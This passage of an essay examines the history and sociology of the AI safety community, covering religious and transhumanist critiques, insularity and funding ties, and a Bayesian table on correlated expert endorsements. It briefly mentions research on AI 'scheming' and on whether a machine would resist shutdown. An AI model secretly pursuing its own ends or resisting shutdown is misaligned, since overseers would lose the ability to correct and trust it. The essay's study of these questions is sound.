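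In September 2026, Torres extended the argument to the word "alignment" in *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres 2026). Torres started from Bostrom's 2002 definition, under which it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity never became posthuman. An aligned superintelligence is one that avoids existential catastrophe, so Torres concluded that alignment, as the field traditionally understood it, means building the transhumanists' utopia. Torres is right about the 2002 definition, but neither MIRI's definition of alignment nor Christiano's mentions posthumans, and a machine could meet either one even if nobody ever left Earth or altered a gene.

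Even if every link back to Galton were sound, that would not make the community's factual claims wrong. Galton developed correlation and regression while studying heredity, and scientists still use both because anyone can check that they work. People can likewise investigate whether a machine would resist being switched off, regardless of who first raised the question. The ancestry matters more for the community's values, because no experiment can show that a future full of posthumans would be better than a long, comfortable human one, or that intelligence makes a life valuable. If a few people with similar backgrounds took such judgements for granted, it is worth knowing where they got them and who had no say.

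### Apocalypse and salvation

Rees and Lanier both compared beliefs about superhuman machines to religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), mainly using the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil. He saw in them a pattern from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts, in which believers feel alienated from the present world and expect to live in purified bodies in a perfect new one. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new body is a computer. Gebru and Torres stress another part of the pattern, that people who expect paradise if AGI goes well also expect doom if it goes badly.

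Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, combined several of these criticisms in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argued that Silicon Valley's leaders believe technology will save humanity, and that this belief suits them because it makes their wealth and growth seem necessary. Much of the book is about whether the promised future is possible. He pointed out that Mars has toxic soil and almost no protection from radiation, and that computing power cannot keep growing exponentially. Like Hanson, he also doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing.

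These are arguments about the world, and readers can assess them without a theory of religion. The arguments about Mars have no bearing on whether a machine will pursue the wrong goal, but those about intelligence do. The latter have become harder to defend now that models such as Claude do part of the AI research.

Torres has called the movements a secular religion, invented by atheists who missed the hope and purpose that religion gives. Brennan replied that atheists have openly looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. An apocalyptic tone also doesn't show that a danger is imaginary. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb set up the Doomsday Clock in 1947, and nuclear weapons could destroy cities.

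The comparison is less damaging because people in the community sometimes changed their minds about important questions, and usually gave their reasons in public. Yudkowsky's target dates for a superhuman machine passed, which counts against his early sense of timing, and he went on expecting one. But he gave up his belief that it would be good by nature, and Karnofsky went from critic to funder.

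### Working outside the universities

For years, most academics did not want to study these questions. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the news site Transformer that they regarded people who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared academics' suspicion to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A community with its own donors and websites could work on the problem anyway. If it had waited for universities to take an interest, far fewer people would have been ready when AI improved.

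It could also work faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science also has serious problems of its own, and some overworked reviewers now use ChatGPT to do their reviews.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes what the community gave up in return. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Grantmakers, grantees and AI company employees often share offices or homes, and some are married to each other. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, and a professional job in alignment isn't enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places,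 some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper.

This has done the field some harm. Computational linguists complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Another group of researchers compared work on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own ends, to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They feared that a tight-knit group who already expected AI to go rogue would read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as the ape researchers had. They took the danger seriously and wanted more careful experiments.

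(Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. That is a reason to check what the site publishes about AI safety, though in this case it published an attack on its funder's own circle.)

Universities might have caught some of these mistakes, but relying on credentials can also keep a field from examining a question. Distinguished academics had dismissed the subject with little argument, as the AAAI's panel did in 2009.

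### Ten authors and one paper

This history should matter more to a reader when she is taking somebody's word than when she is following an argument. She can judge Omohundro's argument about a chess robot without knowing which mailing lists he read, by asking whether the robot's reasons follow from its goal and whether anyone is likely to build a machine like it. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is a personal estimate, so to use it she has to decide how far to trust his judgement, and his training, colleagues and employer all bear on that decision.

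She also has to decide how many separate judgements she has. Suppose she gives a claim about AI a 10 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that ten authors endorse it. If an author who has looked into the matter independently is three times as likely to endorse the claim when it is true as when it is false, then by Bayes' rule each such endorsement multiplies her odds by 3.

| How the ten authors reached their view | The odds increase by a factor of | Probability of the claim |
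|---|---|---|
| Each investigated independently | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 | 99.98% |
| One investigated and wrote a paper, and the other nine repeat it | 3 | 25% |
| One wrote a paper, and the other nine checked it a little (a factor of 1.2 each) | 3 × 1.2⁹ ≈ 15.5 | 63% |

In the last row, the ten authors provide about as much support as two and a half independent ones. If someone finds a serious mistake in the paper, most of that support disappears at once.

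Even in the middle row, the discounted agreement makes the claim more likely than it was before anyone endorsed it. If nine witnesses copied a tenth, that is a reason to ignore the nine, but it isn't evidence that the tenth was wrong. Critics who show that the community's members share their sources weaken the case from agreement, but this doesn't change how good the arguments in those sources are.

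People can also copy one another without reading anything. Lichtenberg describes research on "information cascades", in which people reasonably stop relying on their own judgement because so many others seem to agree. Suppose each person privately gets a hint about whether AI is dangerous that is right two times in three. The first two people get hints that it is dangerous and say so. The third gets the opposite hint, but agrees with them because it is two hints against one. Everyone afterwards is in the same position, so a thousand people may end up agreeing because of two hints. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The 115 million views therefore don't make Coxon more credible than Sharma, who had about 1 million.

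Selection also inflates agreement. If 1,000 students read *Superintelligence*, it convinces 100 of them, and 40 of those take jobs in AI safety, a survey of the 40 will find almost all of them worried. The survey won't include the 900 who weren't convinced, though they shouldn't all count as informed critics, since many may have stopped reading after a chapter. Donors add a second round of selection when they fund the projects they find most promising.

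Because the community neglected Turing and Wiener, their warnings and its early arguments are separate judgements, in a way that Vinge's and Yudkowsky's are not. The two men's warnings also weaken the claim that fear of intelligent machines is a product of transhumanism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* begins its account of existential risk with Wiener's 1960 essay, which came from the science of control systems. But later writers found the two men by looking for forerunners, and a search for people who agreed will miss those who considered the danger and dismissed it, as Samuel did. Both men had also read Butler, so together they add perhaps one or two independent judgements, and neither had a machine on which to test the worry.
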